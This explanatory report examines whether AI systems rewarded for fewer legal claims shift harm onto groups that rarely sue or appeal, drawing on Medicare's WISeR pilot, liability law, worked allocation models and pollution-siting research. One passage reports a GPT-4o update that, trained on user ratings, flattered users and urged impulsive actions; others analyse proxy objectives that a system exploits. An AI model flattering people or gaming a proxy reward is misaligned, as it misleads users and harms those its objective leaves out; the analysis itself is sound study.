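# Liability-minimizing AI and whether it shifts harm onto people with the least legal recourse

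## What is a liability-minimizing AI system, and who has little legal recourse?

Liability is a legal obligation to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Companies and public agencies have long tried to keep theirs low, mostly by taking care, and sometimes by arranging to pay little when they are careless. Software now makes or shapes many of the decisions that create liability, such as whether an insurer covers an operation, which applicants an employer interviews, and when a driverless car brakes. A liability-minimizing AI system is one whose design, training signal or management rewards fewer or cheaper legal claims, complaints or penalties, whether or not anyone intended it. The worry is that if some people rarely sue, complain or appeal, claims can fall while those people go on getting hurt.

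A current example is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US federal health insurance program for older and disabled people. Since January 1, 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval under the pilot for more than a dozen procedures. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that six private technology companies review the requests and that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited them to use AI. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS pays a company for refusing a request that falls outside Medicare's coverage criteria. It calculates the payment by applying a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment to the average regional spending on that procedure. The company loses the money if the doctor resubmits the request and succeeds, or if an appeal reverses the denial.

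Suppose a company wrongly refuses two patients. One patient's doctor appeals and wins, so the company earns nothing for that refusal, but the other patient gives up and the company keeps its fee. CMS has added safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, doctors may resubmit as often as they like at the company's expense, and CMS audits decisions and cuts the pay of inaccurate reviewers. The audits matter most here because they can catch mistakes that no patient reports.

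The pilot has started badly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records and released about 1,000 pages of them. Writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. This is the interpretation of a party to the lawsuit, but CMS also had concerns. Hanson reports that between January and March it confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. These accounts don't establish whether the harm fell evenly on all patients or more heavily on those who don't appeal.

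The claim rate is the share of harms in a group that lead to a lawsuit, complaint or appeal. Residual harm is the harm that remains after a system's operator has taken its precautions. A proxy objective is a measurable target used in place of what people really want, such as "denials that survive appeal" in place of "correct denials". The overturn rate, which insurers and regulators often cite, is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, so it leaves out everyone who never appealed.

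### The bad man and the driverless car

The idea of treating law purely as a set of penalties to avoid is much older than AI. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, advised anyone who wanted to know the law "and nothing else" to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man doesn't care about ethics. He wants to stay out of jail and keep his money, so he asks only what the courts are likely to do. On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that certain conduct will have unpleasant consequences. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He thought the law recorded a society's moral life, and he offered the bad man as a device for studying the law clearly.

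*Amoral Machines* (Casey, 2017) predicted that profit-seeking firms would design robots to limit their own legal exposure, rather than to follow any of the ethical theories philosophers were then debating for driverless cars. Such a firm has reason to reduce "justiciable" harm, meaning harm that a court can make it pay for, but no financial reason to reduce any other kind.

In his example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road from behind parked cars, and a driverless car cannot stop in time. It can hit the five, or swerve so hard that it overturns and injures its one passenger. Under strict liability, the manufacturer pays for every injury regardless of fault. One payout costs less than five, so the cheapest program swerves. Under contributory negligence, victims whose own carelessness helped cause the accident recover nothing. The teenagers ran into traffic, so their injuries cost the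 manufacturer nothing, while the passenger's injury still costs one payout. The cheapest program now drives straight on, although nothing of moral importance has changed.

Casey varies the legal rule and assumes that everyone entitled to money will collect it. Without that assumption, the program's choice can change even if the rule stays the same. Suppose strict liability applies, every injury carries the same damages, and the passenger is certain to claim successfully. If each of the five teenagers has less than a one-in-five chance of doing so, their injuries together have a lower expected cost than the passenger's, and the program with the lowest expected cost hits the teenagers.

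Casey offers little evidence of how far real firms behave this way. He points to Tesla, which tied its Autopilot's speed closely to the posted limit, but a firm could do that out of respect for traffic law. He also concedes in a footnote that insurance, administrative costs, public backlash and uncertain courts complicate a firm's calculation, but argues that they make its behavior more nuanced without making it more ethical. That argument seems too hasty for his own example, since headlines about five injured teenagers could cost a carmaker far more than a passenger's lawsuit. It is more persuasive for small, scattered harms that never make the news.

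Casey concludes optimistically that because citizens write the laws, they can give a bad robot as much reason as a good one to behave well. That works only if people can use those laws.

### How a system comes to minimize liability

The most direct way to make an AI system minimize liability is to give it an explicit cost term. Casey describes decision software that multiplies the likelihood of each outcome by its cost and adds the results. He compares it with a test for negligence from the American judge Learned Hand, who weighed the burden of a precaution (B) against the probability of an accident (P) times the resulting loss (L). Hand's L is the loss to society, but a profit-seeking firm counts only what it expects to pay, so an injury that will never produce a claim adds almost nothing to the sum.

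Developers can also produce a liability-minimizing system by training on complaints, without writing down a price for anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the model to give the kinds of answers users rated well. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. Ratings are very different from lawsuits, but they share a weakness as training signals. Someone pleased by bad advice rates it well, and someone who never rates anything adds nothing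 to the signal.

In the same episode, managers did the selecting. Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because a small trial suggested that ordinary users liked it. An insurer could similarly select for low legal exposure by trying several versions of its claims software and keeping whichever drew the fewest appeals. It might never mention liability to its engineers. A court or an auditor could find an explicit cost term in the software's code, but the insurer's choice would leave only a record of business decisions that looked sensible.

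### Recourse as a chain

Legal recourse here means a person's practical ability to notice a harm, trace it to someone, bring a claim or complaint, win, and collect. People who drop out at one step never reach the next. If half drop out at each of the five steps, about 3 in 100 collect any money.

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) give the standard account of the early steps, which they call naming, blaming and claiming. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Naming meant coming to see the condition as an injury, blaming meant holding the employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible, and claiming meant asking one of them for a remedy. They argue that most attrition happens at these early stages, where courts don't see it, and that social position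 helps determine who gets through. In one of their hypothetical cases, 30 percent of a population exposed to radiation develops cancer but only 10 percent know they are sick, so at most a third of those with cancer can make a claim, however good the lawyers are.

Felstiner and colleagues concluded that easier access to court could widen the inequality it is supposed to narrow. Small claims courts and free lawyers help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it, so they could increase inequality if those people are better off to begin with. Automated decisions differ in how easily the people they harm can take those two steps. A patient who gets a denial letter at least knows that someone has refused something, but a job applicant whom a screening program ranks four-hundredth hears nothing and may never learn that the program exists.

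People who do bring claims often face a more practiced opponent. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), divided litigants into one-shotters, who go to court rarely, and repeat players, such as insurance companies, which fight many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. Repeat players write the form contracts, keep specialists on hand and lobby over the rules. They can settle cases likely to set an unfavorable precedent and fight those likely to set a favorable one. A one-shotter's claim may be worth less than the cost of enforcing it. Galanter added in a footnote that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents resign themselves.

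Scholars still dispute why the haves win. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"*, a review of the research, found many studies showing that repeat players are relatively successful, although many of these only compared organizations with individuals. *A Classic at 25* objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself matters in litigation. A company that runs an automated decision system usually has the money and is a repeat player, so the scholarly dispute may make little practical difference to the people on the other side.

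Poverty further limits legal recourse in the United States. The government provides a lawyer to criminal defendants who cannot afford one, but people generally have no such right in civil cases, even when they could lose a home or a livelihood, according to the Legal Services Corporation (2022), which Congress created in 1974 to fund legal aid. Low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The organizations it funds turn away 49% of eligible applicants, about 1.8 million people a year, for lack of resources, and only 29% of those they help get full representation. To qualify in 2026, a family of four in the contiguous states can earn at most $41,250, based on the figures in *LSC says $2 billion needed*.

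The 92% figure predates the budget request and comes from a 2021 survey that the research organization NORC conducted for the corporation's report *The Justice Gap* (2022). According to *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), a summary by the legal-aid provider PSLS, 74% of low-income households in that study had at least one civil legal problem in a year, and 20% had ten or more. The corporation cites these numbers when it asks Congress for money. They measure unmet need for legal help rather than unfiled claims, since some people complain or appeal successfully without a lawyer. Still, they make it plausible that claim rates among poor Americans are low.

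### Which AI harms reach federal court

Court records offer another way to examine the gap between harm and claims. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) compares the topics of US federal court opinions about AI with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms. Yu and Hutson searched a government archive of opinions for artificial intelligence and machine learning, and kept 559, dated 2006 to 2026, in which AI was central to the dispute. GPT-5, a language model, sorted most of them by topic, and human annotators checked a sample.

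The incidents and the court opinions differ greatly in subject matter. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups account for 147 incidents, or 14.88% of the total. The matching category of opinions, which includes bias and civil-rights claims, has 22, or 3.9% of all 559. However, 217 of the opinions concern the use of AI in litigation itself, such as a party filing AI-written documents. Without those, the share is 6.4%, still less than half the share among incidents. Intellectual property is more common among the opinions, with 135 against two incidents in the nearest category. Failures of AI systems to work safely make up 26.42% of incidents, and disinformation and surveillance another 8.50%. Neither has a clear counterpart among the court topics.

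Yu and Hutson attribute much of this to legal doctrine. In constitutional equal-protection cases, plaintiffs must prove intent, which is hard to do when the software is opaque. They cannot rely on disparate impact alone, the theory that a neutral rule can be unlawful because it burdens a protected group more. Arbitration clauses keep some disputes out of court. Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, ends others early. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that it barred claims over the recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the algorithm had done any harm. Plaintiffs therefore turn to statutes that let them sue. An Illinois statute, for instance, lets individuals sue over the collection of their facial geometry, and it recurs throughout the 43 data-protection opinions.

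The comparison is a crude measure of claim rates. The incident database does not record every harm, and it was never likely to include many patent disputes. Federal opinions leave out state court cases, most settlements and all complaints to regulators, and the search would have missed cases that use only the word "algorithm". The study also sorts harms by type and does not report the victims' income or education. It does show that a company relying on its federal docket would get a badly distorted picture of what its AI systems do to people.

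### The prediction

Suppose two groups use the same service and face the same risks, but one claims less often for reasons unrelated to how badly it gets hurt. If the operator begins to reward fewer or cheaper claims, the low-claiming group's share of the remaining harm should rise, because its harms cost the operator less. This report calls that shift drift of harm. For example, if each group starts with 100 wrongful denials a year and the operator's new precautions cut them to 40 for the high-claiming group and 80 for the low-claiming group, the low-claiming group's share rises from half to two-thirds, even though its members are safer than before.

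Displacement is a stronger claim: that protecting one group raises the absolute harm to the other. In the same example, wrongful denials in the low-claiming group would rise from 100 to, say, 120. This could happen if the operator had a fixed number of human reviewers and moved them onto the files of people likely to appeal.

A gap between the groups by itself would not confirm either one, because software often makes more mistakes about people who rarely appear in its training data, even if its operator has no fear of lawsuits. The evidence also has to link the gap to the cost of claims, for instance by showing that the gap widens when one group loses the ability to sue and narrows when that group regains it.

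Exclusion happens when the operator refuses to serve, or stops serving, people it expects to create liability. These may well be the people with the strongest recourse, since they are the most likely to sue, so exclusion can shift the burden in the opposite direction from drift. Exclusion is also easy to mistake for success, because the operator's count of harms leaves out people it never serves.

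## Why would minimizing liability move harm instead of reducing it?

An operator's total harm and its expected liability are two different sums over the same injuries:

total harm = H₁ + H₂ + …

expected liability = H₁c₁w₁D₁ + H₂c₂w₂D₂ + …

H is the number of injuries in a group, c is the group's claim rate, w is the chance that a claim wins, and D is the damages from a winning claim. Multiplying c, w and D gives the operator's average cost per injury in that group. If this cost were the same for every group, total liability would rise and fall with total injuries, and minimizing liability would also minimize harm. When the cost differs, the operator saves more money by protecting the people whose injuries cost it more.

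Because the three factors multiply, halving each of them cuts the price of an injury to one-eighth. The formula leaves out bad publicity and the legal fees that an operator pays even on claims it defeats, so it understates the price of some injuries. Courts can also raise the price, for instance by multiplying damages when few victims sue.

### Forty reviewers and two groups

A hypothetical company's software makes decisions about two groups of people. Without any checks, its mistakes would injure 100 people a year in each group. The groups differ only in their claim rates, 20% and 2%. The company has 40 human reviewers who catch mistakes before they hurt anyone, and if it assigns x of them to one group's files, 100·e^(−x/10) injuries remain in that group. Ten reviewers cut the injuries to about 37, and twenty cut them to 13.5. Each additional reviewer prevents roughly a tenth of the remaining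 injuries, so the first few prevent the most.

A company that wanted to minimize harm would send each reviewer wherever they would prevent the most injuries, which here means an equal split. A company that wants to minimize liability multiplies the injuries prevented by their price. It keeps moving reviewers until the last one saves the same amount of money in either group:

p₁ × (injuries one more reviewer would prevent in group 1) = p₂ × (injuries one more reviewer would prevent in group 2)

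where p is the price of an injury. Since a reviewer prevents about a tenth of the remaining injuries in either group, the rule simplifies to p₁H₁ = p₂H₂. Injuries in the high-claiming group cost ten times as much, so the company stops when the low-claiming group has ten times as many of them. That requires a gap of 10 × ln(10), or about 23 reviewers, which splits the 40 into 31.5 and 8.5.

| Reviewers (high-claiming / low-claiming) | Injuries, high-claiming group | Injuries, low-claiming group | Total injuries | Expected claims |
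|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 200 | 22.0 |
| 20 / 20 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 27.1 | 2.98 |
| 25 / 15 | 8.2 | 22.3 | 30.5 | 2.09 |
| 31.5 / 8.5 | 4.3 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 1.71 |

Compared with an equal split, minimizing claims cuts them by 43% but raises total harm by 74%. The low-claiming group's share of the injuries rises from half to 91%. The company's records would not show this shift, because it should expect 0.86 claims a year from each group. A fairness check that compared claim counts would find the groups equal.

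The low-claiming group's injuries fall from 100 with no reviewers to 42.8, but that is still more than three times as many as under an equal split. The result is displacement if the company began with 20 reviewers on each group and moved 11.5 of them, but only drift if it began with none.

The shift in harm also depends on the number of reviewers being fixed. If the company could hire as many reviewers as would pay for themselves, each group's protection would depend only on what its own injuries cost the company, and more lawsuits from one group would not pull reviewers away from the other. Even then, the group that files fewer claims would get less protection.

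### Precautions that protect everyone, and precautions that move danger

Reviewers are a separable precaution, meaning the company can give them to some people and withhold them from others. Many other precautions are shared, meaning they can't be limited to one group. For example, suppose a software bug causes half the injuries in each group. With no reviewers in place, fixing it would cut injuries from 200 to 100 and claims from 22 to 11, and each group's share of the harm would stay at half.

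The low-claiming group benefits from the repair because it avoids 50 injuries, even though those injuries would have produced only one of the 11 claims the company saves. Its low claim rate can still hurt it, because the company will pay for the repair only if it costs less than those 11 claims. If both groups had claimed at 20%, the repair would have saved 20 claims, and the company would have been willing to spend more on it. But any injuries that result from underspending fall on both groups equally.

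Arbel and Shapira's *Theory of the Nudnik* defends habitual complainers on similar grounds. "Nudnik" is Yiddish for a pest, and here means a customer who complains when most people wouldn't bother. The complaints draw attention to a seller's misconduct, and the seller may respond by improving its service for all customers, including those who never complain.

A diverting precaution moves danger from one group to another. Law professor Ronen Avraham (2015) gives an example in *Is Race- and Sex-Based Targeting Efficient*, an early draft of an article on discrimination in injury law. Avraham imagines a manager at the delivery company FedEx who knows that accidents in Black neighborhoods cost less in damages than accidents in white ones. The manager has reason to make drivers slow down in white neighborhoods. Since slow driving delays deliveries, the manager also has reason to send more trucks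 through Black neighborhoods, where accidents caused by speeding cost the company less.

If a new route prevented 20 injuries in the high-claiming group but caused 40 more in the low-claiming group, in the earlier example without reviewers, total injuries would rise from 200 to 220 while expected claims would fall from 22 to 18.8. Because injured people in the first group claim ten times as often, the company gains from moving injuries to the second group as long as each injury prevented causes fewer than ten new ones. Casey's example of a driverless car that must either hit the teenagers or injure its passenger involves the same kind of choice.

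So the same incentive can produce no drift, some drift, or outright displacement of harm, depending on which precautions the operator can take. It is hasty to argue that liability-minimizing systems shift harm in general without specifying which precautions are available.

### What the system has to know about people

An operator can favor people who would be expensive to harm only if it can identify them before anyone gets hurt. If the files gave no clue about who would claim, the company with 40 reviewers would expect an 11% claim rate from everyone, and it would best minimize claims by dividing the reviewers equally.

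Even a rough prediction of who will claim is enough to start shifting harm onto people who are less likely to. Suppose the software correctly labels four-fifths of each group as likely or unlikely to claim. To minimize claims, the company would assign about 25 reviewers to the files labeled likely and 15 to the others. Total injuries rise by 15% compared with an equal split, and the low-claiming group suffers 65% of all injuries. Mislabeling gives some members of that group better protection and some members of the high-claiming group worse protection.

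The software can work without data on anyone's income or whether they have a lawyer, because other information can stand in for it. Avraham's delivery company uses the neighborhood. Other software might use an earlier complaint, the language in which someone filled out a form, or a letter from a patient advocate. Arbel and Shapira argue that sellers can use predictive analytics to spot likely complainers in advance, and then avoid selling to them or disarm them before they draw attention to a problem. In a reply, *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism* (Furth, 2021) warns that sellers often treat complainers better than other customers, either to silence them or to keep their business, and that the results could be regressive. A seller that can identify the complainers may find it cheaper to look after them than to fix the problem for everyone, which leaves other customers exposed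 to it.

The sorting can also happen by accident. Say the company trains its software to find likely mistakes, but its records count a decision as a mistake only if someone appealed and won. If every appeal succeeds, the records show 20 mistakes in one group and two in the other, although there were 100 in each. The software will learn that decisions about the low-claiming group are nearly always right. Even engineers who wanted to prevent injuries would then assign too few reviewers to that group.

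### How lost earnings set the price of an injury

Expected liability depends on the size of damages as well as on claim rates. When an injury stops someone from working, US courts award damages for lost earnings. A child has no work record, so experts estimate future earnings from tables of average wages, life expectancy and years of work. Many of these tables separate people by race or sex. *Biased Damages Awards* (Dominioni, 2018) gives a simple calculation for two-year-olds, multiplying average US incomes in 2015 by 35 years of work. A white boy would get about $2.12 million and a Black girl $1.07 million for the same injury, so D in the liability formula is about half as large for the girl.

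Avraham and Yuracko (2017), in *Torts and Discrimination*, argue that damages of this kind give companies an incentive to target people by race and sex. "Targeting" here means redirecting accidental harm, and requires no wish to hurt anyone. Avraham's draft gives the example of a company that runs buses for private schools. It has some safe new buses and some risky old ones, and its drivers range from very good to inexperienced. The manager can cut costs by sending the best buses and drivers to boys' schools in white neighborhoods and the worst to girls' schools in Black neighborhoods. Even if the number of accidents stays the same, the company pays less for them. Its legal department advises that this is perfectly acceptable. Because the company has a fixed number of safe buses, assigning one to a boys' school leaves fewer for girls' schools.

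Low damages also reduce the claim rate. Personal injury lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the award, so they turn down cases that are worth too little. Critics of the tables argue that smaller expected awards make it harder for women and minorities to find a lawyer (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019, *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity*). If halving damages also halves the claim rate, the expected payout for an injury falls by three-quarters.

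Avraham's evidence that companies behave this way is weak. He cites a leaked 2005 Walmart memo that suggested adding physical tasks to every job to discourage unhealthy applicants. Walmart was considering sorting people by their expected cost, but that cost was health care, not liability. He concedes that no leaked memo confirms similar calculations about liability within the United States. The incentive also does not always disadvantage women. They live longer on average, which can raise their awards for future medical care, and Avraham notes that a company facing mostly such costs might reverse its priorities.

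Defenders of earnings-based damages argue that injury law tries to put victims back where they would have been without the injury, and someone who would have earned less has lost less money. If a court awarded the average wage to both a surgeon and a cleaner, it would pay the surgeon too little and the cleaner too much. On this view, unequal awards are a symptom of inequality in society, and anti-discrimination laws or taxes are the right tools to address it. Some economists go further, saying companies should spend less on protecting poorer people, because they measure the value of a precaution by what the potential victims would pay for it, and poorer people can afford to pay less.

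The compensation argument works best for an adult with a settled career. It is much weaker for a child, because the tables replace facts that don't exist yet. The tables can also be badly wrong. Dominioni notes that in 1995 the Census Bureau projected a life expectancy of 62.5 years for Black males born in 2015, but the actual figure was already 72.5 by 2014. For white males the projection was only about four years too low. The argument also concerns what a victim should receive after an accident, and it doesn't remove the incentive that this amount gives a company beforehand.

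Avraham admits that it is extremely difficult to show that targeting is inefficient by the usual standards of economics. Much depends on how harm is measured. Earnings-based damages track lost dollars fairly well, but they discount the injuries of the poor if harm is measured by the injury itself, such as a broken spine. Nothing in compensation theory justifies a similar discount for people who are unlikely to file claims, because a victim who never sues has lost just as much as one who does.

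Courts and legislatures have done something to limit the use of race and sex in calculating damages, but little to limit the use of income. In 2015 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, heard the case of a boy with lead poisoning whose parents both had bachelor's degrees. The defendant's expert argued that the boy was less likely to get a degree because he was Hispanic. Weinstein ruled that using ethnicity to reduce damages was unconstitutional, but other courts kept admitting such statistics, according to *Putting a Price on Your Child* (Owens, 2024). Mallery (2023) described race and gender tables as almost universally accepted in American courts.

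California became the first state to ban the practice by statute, in a law that took effect in January 2020. The text in LegiScan's *CA SB41* forbids reducing damages for lost earnings "based on race, ethnicity, or gender". New Jersey passed a similar law in 2022, which also stops parties from relying on statistical tables alone unless everyone in the case agrees. North Carolina has used a single life-expectancy table for everybody since 1997. In Congress, similar bills repeatedly failed in committee, and Senator Cory Booker introduced another in June 2025, according to Congress.wiki (2025). A New York bill would also forbid reductions based on disability, immigration status and several other traits, but BillTrack50's *Protecting Rights in Civil Earnings Determinations (P.R.I.C.E.D) Act* (2025) still listed it in committee in January 2026.

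All of these reforms still allow courts to award less when the victim earned less. A California court can no longer reduce a cleaner's award for lost wages because she is a woman, but it can still base the award on what cleaners earn. Dominioni found a similar limit in England, France and Italy. Courts there don't use race-based tables, but English and French courts may consider the family's social and economic position when they estimate what an injured child would have earned.

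### When the objective leaves a group out

If a group never files claims, the liability formula leaves out its injuries. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a general version of this problem. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

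Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so it would not yet have settled.

That outcome is tolerable if the floors are high, but the second theorem gives the conditions for a worse one. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of achievable states with utility of at least u is compact. This roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Optimizing any incomplete proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing will then eventually bring utility down to any chosen u or lower, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough floor. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for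 some proxies. Diminishing returns and two technical conditions are together enough to make the set compact. Diminishing returns here means that the benefit of each attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward it only for the first two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

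The model applies to liability if we treat each group's safety as an attribute. If the low-claiming group's claim rate were zero, the company would put all 40 reviewers on the other group, leaving 1.8 injuries there and 100 in the neglected group. The neglected group's safety would then be at its floor, which is the level it would have without reviewers. Precautions that divert danger put the floor much lower, because the company can keep sending more danger to people who never claim. A shared precaution doesn't fit the model well, since the company gains nothing from withholding it from one group.

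A group with a 2% claim rate still counts in the objective, so the theorems don't cover it. But in the worked example, the company stops assigning reviewers to the group whose injuries cost less once they cost about one fifty-fifth as much as the other group's. A claim rate below roughly 0.37% therefore has the same effect as zero. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a slightly wrong objective can also lead to severe misalignment. In its main example, a system earns a small reward for reaching a stepping stone toward its real goal, and the policy with the highest average reward is to stay there. Lower complaint numbers could become such a stepping stone, but the result depends on how long the system must wait between rewards and may not carry over to a claims department.

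One response is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting a system's optimization power. The example of the 40 reviewers shows why this might help. Minimizing claims fully means moving 11.5 reviewers away from an equal split. Moving just the first five achieves 70% of the reduction in claims and causes 17% of the extra injuries. Total harm is lowest at an equal split, so small departures from it do little damage, but each additional reviewer taken from the low-claiming group does more damage than the one before.

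Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can do better by regularly revising the robot's objective, if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough. Their model assumes the person can see every attribute, including those missing from the objective. A company that learns about injuries only through claims does not have that information.

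## Do polluting facilities go where opposition is weakest?

Companies were deciding whom to expose to danger long before they had software for it. The neighbors of an incinerator or hazardous waste plant bear most of its risk, and some neighborhoods fight harder than others to keep one out. If operators put danger wherever it costs them least, these plants should end up near people who are unlikely to organize or sue. Siting is an imperfect test of this prediction because neighbors usually act before anyone gets hurt, so the developer risks delay and legal fees more than damages. But siting decisions leave public records, and researchers have argued over them for decades.

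A developer who cared only about money would compare sites by adding up three costs:

cost of a site = land + transport + q × K

Here q is the chance that neighbors mount a serious campaign, and K is what that campaign would cost the developer. Suppose land and transport cost $20 million at one site and $22 million at another, and a campaign would cost $10 million at either. If the chance of a campaign is 50% at the first site and 10% at the second, the expected totals are $25 million and $23 million, so the developer picks the second site despite its higher land and transport costs. If those costs were $25 million at the second site, the developer would pick the first and risk a campaign. Weak opposition therefore determines the choice only when the sites' other costs are close, and researchers looking for its effect have to separate it from the effects of land prices and truck routes. The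 people who would breathe the smoke affect the developer's calculation only if they make a campaign more likely.

### The Cerrell report

In 1984 the Los Angeles consulting firm Cerrell Associates wrote *Political Difficulties Facing Waste-to-Energy Conversion Plant Siting* for the California Waste Management Board. The state was running out of landfill space. Cities and companies had planned 43 large plants to burn garbage for energy, and local opposition was holding up most of them. Cerrell set out to learn who objected, who didn't, and which sites would cause the least trouble. Energy Justice Network, an advocacy group, reprints the full text with a hostile introduction in *Cerrell Associates' Environmental Discrimination*.

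Cerrell reviewed earlier surveys, interviewed people in the industry, and sent questionnaires to the officials and planners behind the projects, 54% of whom replied. It concluded that the most likely opponents were young or middle-aged, college-educated and liberal, and that the least likely were older people with a high school education or less who favored free markets. The firm found that people of every class resented having such a plant nearby, but that those with more education, income and occupational prestige had better means of opposing it. It advised developers to choose sites more than five miles from middle- and higher-status neighborhoods.

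That advice gives different weight to equal objections, much as the company with 40 reviewers does to equal injuries. It is also closer to conclusive evidence than anything Avraham found for accident liability, since a state agency paid for it.

The rest of the report is less damning than its reputation. Cerrell called low income "not a reliable indicator" of acquiescence and told developers to expect opposition in poor neighborhoods too. It warned that shipping a city's garbage to a distant rural town had not worked. It preferred a heavy industrial area with few homes or shops, close to the people whose garbage the plant would burn. Such a site has fewer neighbors to complain or get sick, so avoiding opposition could also reduce harm. But the two goals don't always align. Under Cerrell's scoring of distance, a site with no homes within one mile could rate well despite a high concentration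 of homes within five miles, and air pollution can travel that far.

The report became widely known about three years later, when the *Los Angeles Times* wrote about it. Soon afterwards Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an activist newsletter, gave its impression that the report's ideas were in use across the country. The Energy Justice Network introduction calls the report the "Master Plan" for siting. Part of the introduction's evidence is that almost every new community group that advocates had helped since 1984 fit the Cerrell profile. But those groups sought help because they were resisting, so they are awkward evidence that people who fit the profile don't resist.

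The introduction also notes that California built only three of the 43 incinerators, all in communities of color. Cerrell described two of them, in Commerce and Long Beach, as projects with sites already chosen in 1984, so its advice can't have determined where they went. Nobody from the public came to the hearing in Commerce. In Long Beach, developers brought in an environmental group that had defeated a plan for an oil pipeline a few years earlier. The developers changed the design in response to its members' concerns and won their support.

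Organized neighbors evidently helped stop some of the other 40 plants entirely, rather than just pushing them to another part of California. Opposition wasn't the only obstacle the plants faced. Those cancellations spared everyone who might have lived beside the incinerators, but the garbage still had to go somewhere, so part of the burden probably stayed with the neighbors of existing landfills.

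### Hamilton's test

The Cerrell report is only advice, which can be ignored. *Testing for environmental racism* (Hamilton, 1995) examined companies' plans to add capacity at commercial hazardous waste facilities across the United States between 1987 and 1992. Zip codes with a planned net expansion were on average 25% nonwhite, compared with 18% for those without one.

Hamilton tested three explanations for such gaps. Polluters or politicians might discriminate, accepting a worse site to put waste near minorities. Residents with less income or education might be willing to pay less for clean surroundings, which would make them cheaper to compensate. Or companies might avoid places where residents are likely to act together and raise the project's cost.

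The last of these is hard to measure, because when a company avoids a neighborhood that would protest, there is no protest to observe. Hamilton used voter turnout as a stand-in. Voting, like fighting a waste plant, takes up a person's time for a benefit that everyone shares, and turnout can be measured whether or not a plant ever comes. Boyce, Klemer and colleagues (1999), who used turnout to compare US states, added that less powerful people are less likely to vote and also have fewer other ways to influence politics, such as giving money.

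The likelihood of collective action best explained which neighborhoods companies chose for expansion. Race had no separate effect once Hamilton accounted for the other factors, and Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, count his study among those that found none.

This is the best direct evidence from siting for the prediction, because it implies that a company indifferent to race could still produce a racial gap by avoiding expensive opponents. But people with more education and income vote more, so turnout may partly measure what residents would pay for clean air, or how well connected they are. The planned expansions may also never be built. And because expansions happen where neighbors have already failed to keep a facility out, the result may not hold for new sites.

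Hamilton's finding of no race effect is evidence against companies choosing areas because their residents were minorities, but it doesn't show that the outcome was racially neutral. If past discrimination left Black residents less likely to vote, or gave them less reason to think that voting would help, then comparing neighborhoods with equal turnout removes part of the effect of race.

### Cheap land, bad maps and who came first

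Companies want cheap land, low operating costs and good roads, and they may find all of these where poor people and minorities happen to live. The plant may also have arrived before the poorer residents. It could open in an average neighborhood, after which property values fall, richer residents leave, and poorer people move in because they can afford the rent.

Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how large the disparity is, but for years researchers couldn't agree that there was one. Mohai and Saha traced much of the disagreement to how earlier national studies determined who lived near a facility. Those studies compared zip codes or census tracts (areas the Census Bureau uses for counting people) that contained a facility with those that didn't. But 49% of the country's hazardous waste facilities were within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary, and 71% were within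 half a mile, so a family across the street from a plant could count as living in an area without one. Tracts also ranged from under a tenth of a square mile to more than 7,500 square miles, so some people counted as living near a facility were far from it.

Mohai and Saha instead drew circles around the facilities and compared the people inside with the people outside. They found a much larger racial disparity than earlier national studies had. It persisted after they controlled for economic conditions and for sociopolitical ones, meaning a community's capacity to resist. They took this as a sign of factors tied more closely to race, perhaps deliberate targeting or housing discrimination.

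Their result confirms that the burden is unequal but suggests that weak opposition doesn't account for all of it. It also casts some doubt on Hamilton's finding, which was based on zip codes. But nobody can measure a neighborhood's capacity to resist very well, and when the measure is poor, some of the effect of that capacity appears to be an effect of race.

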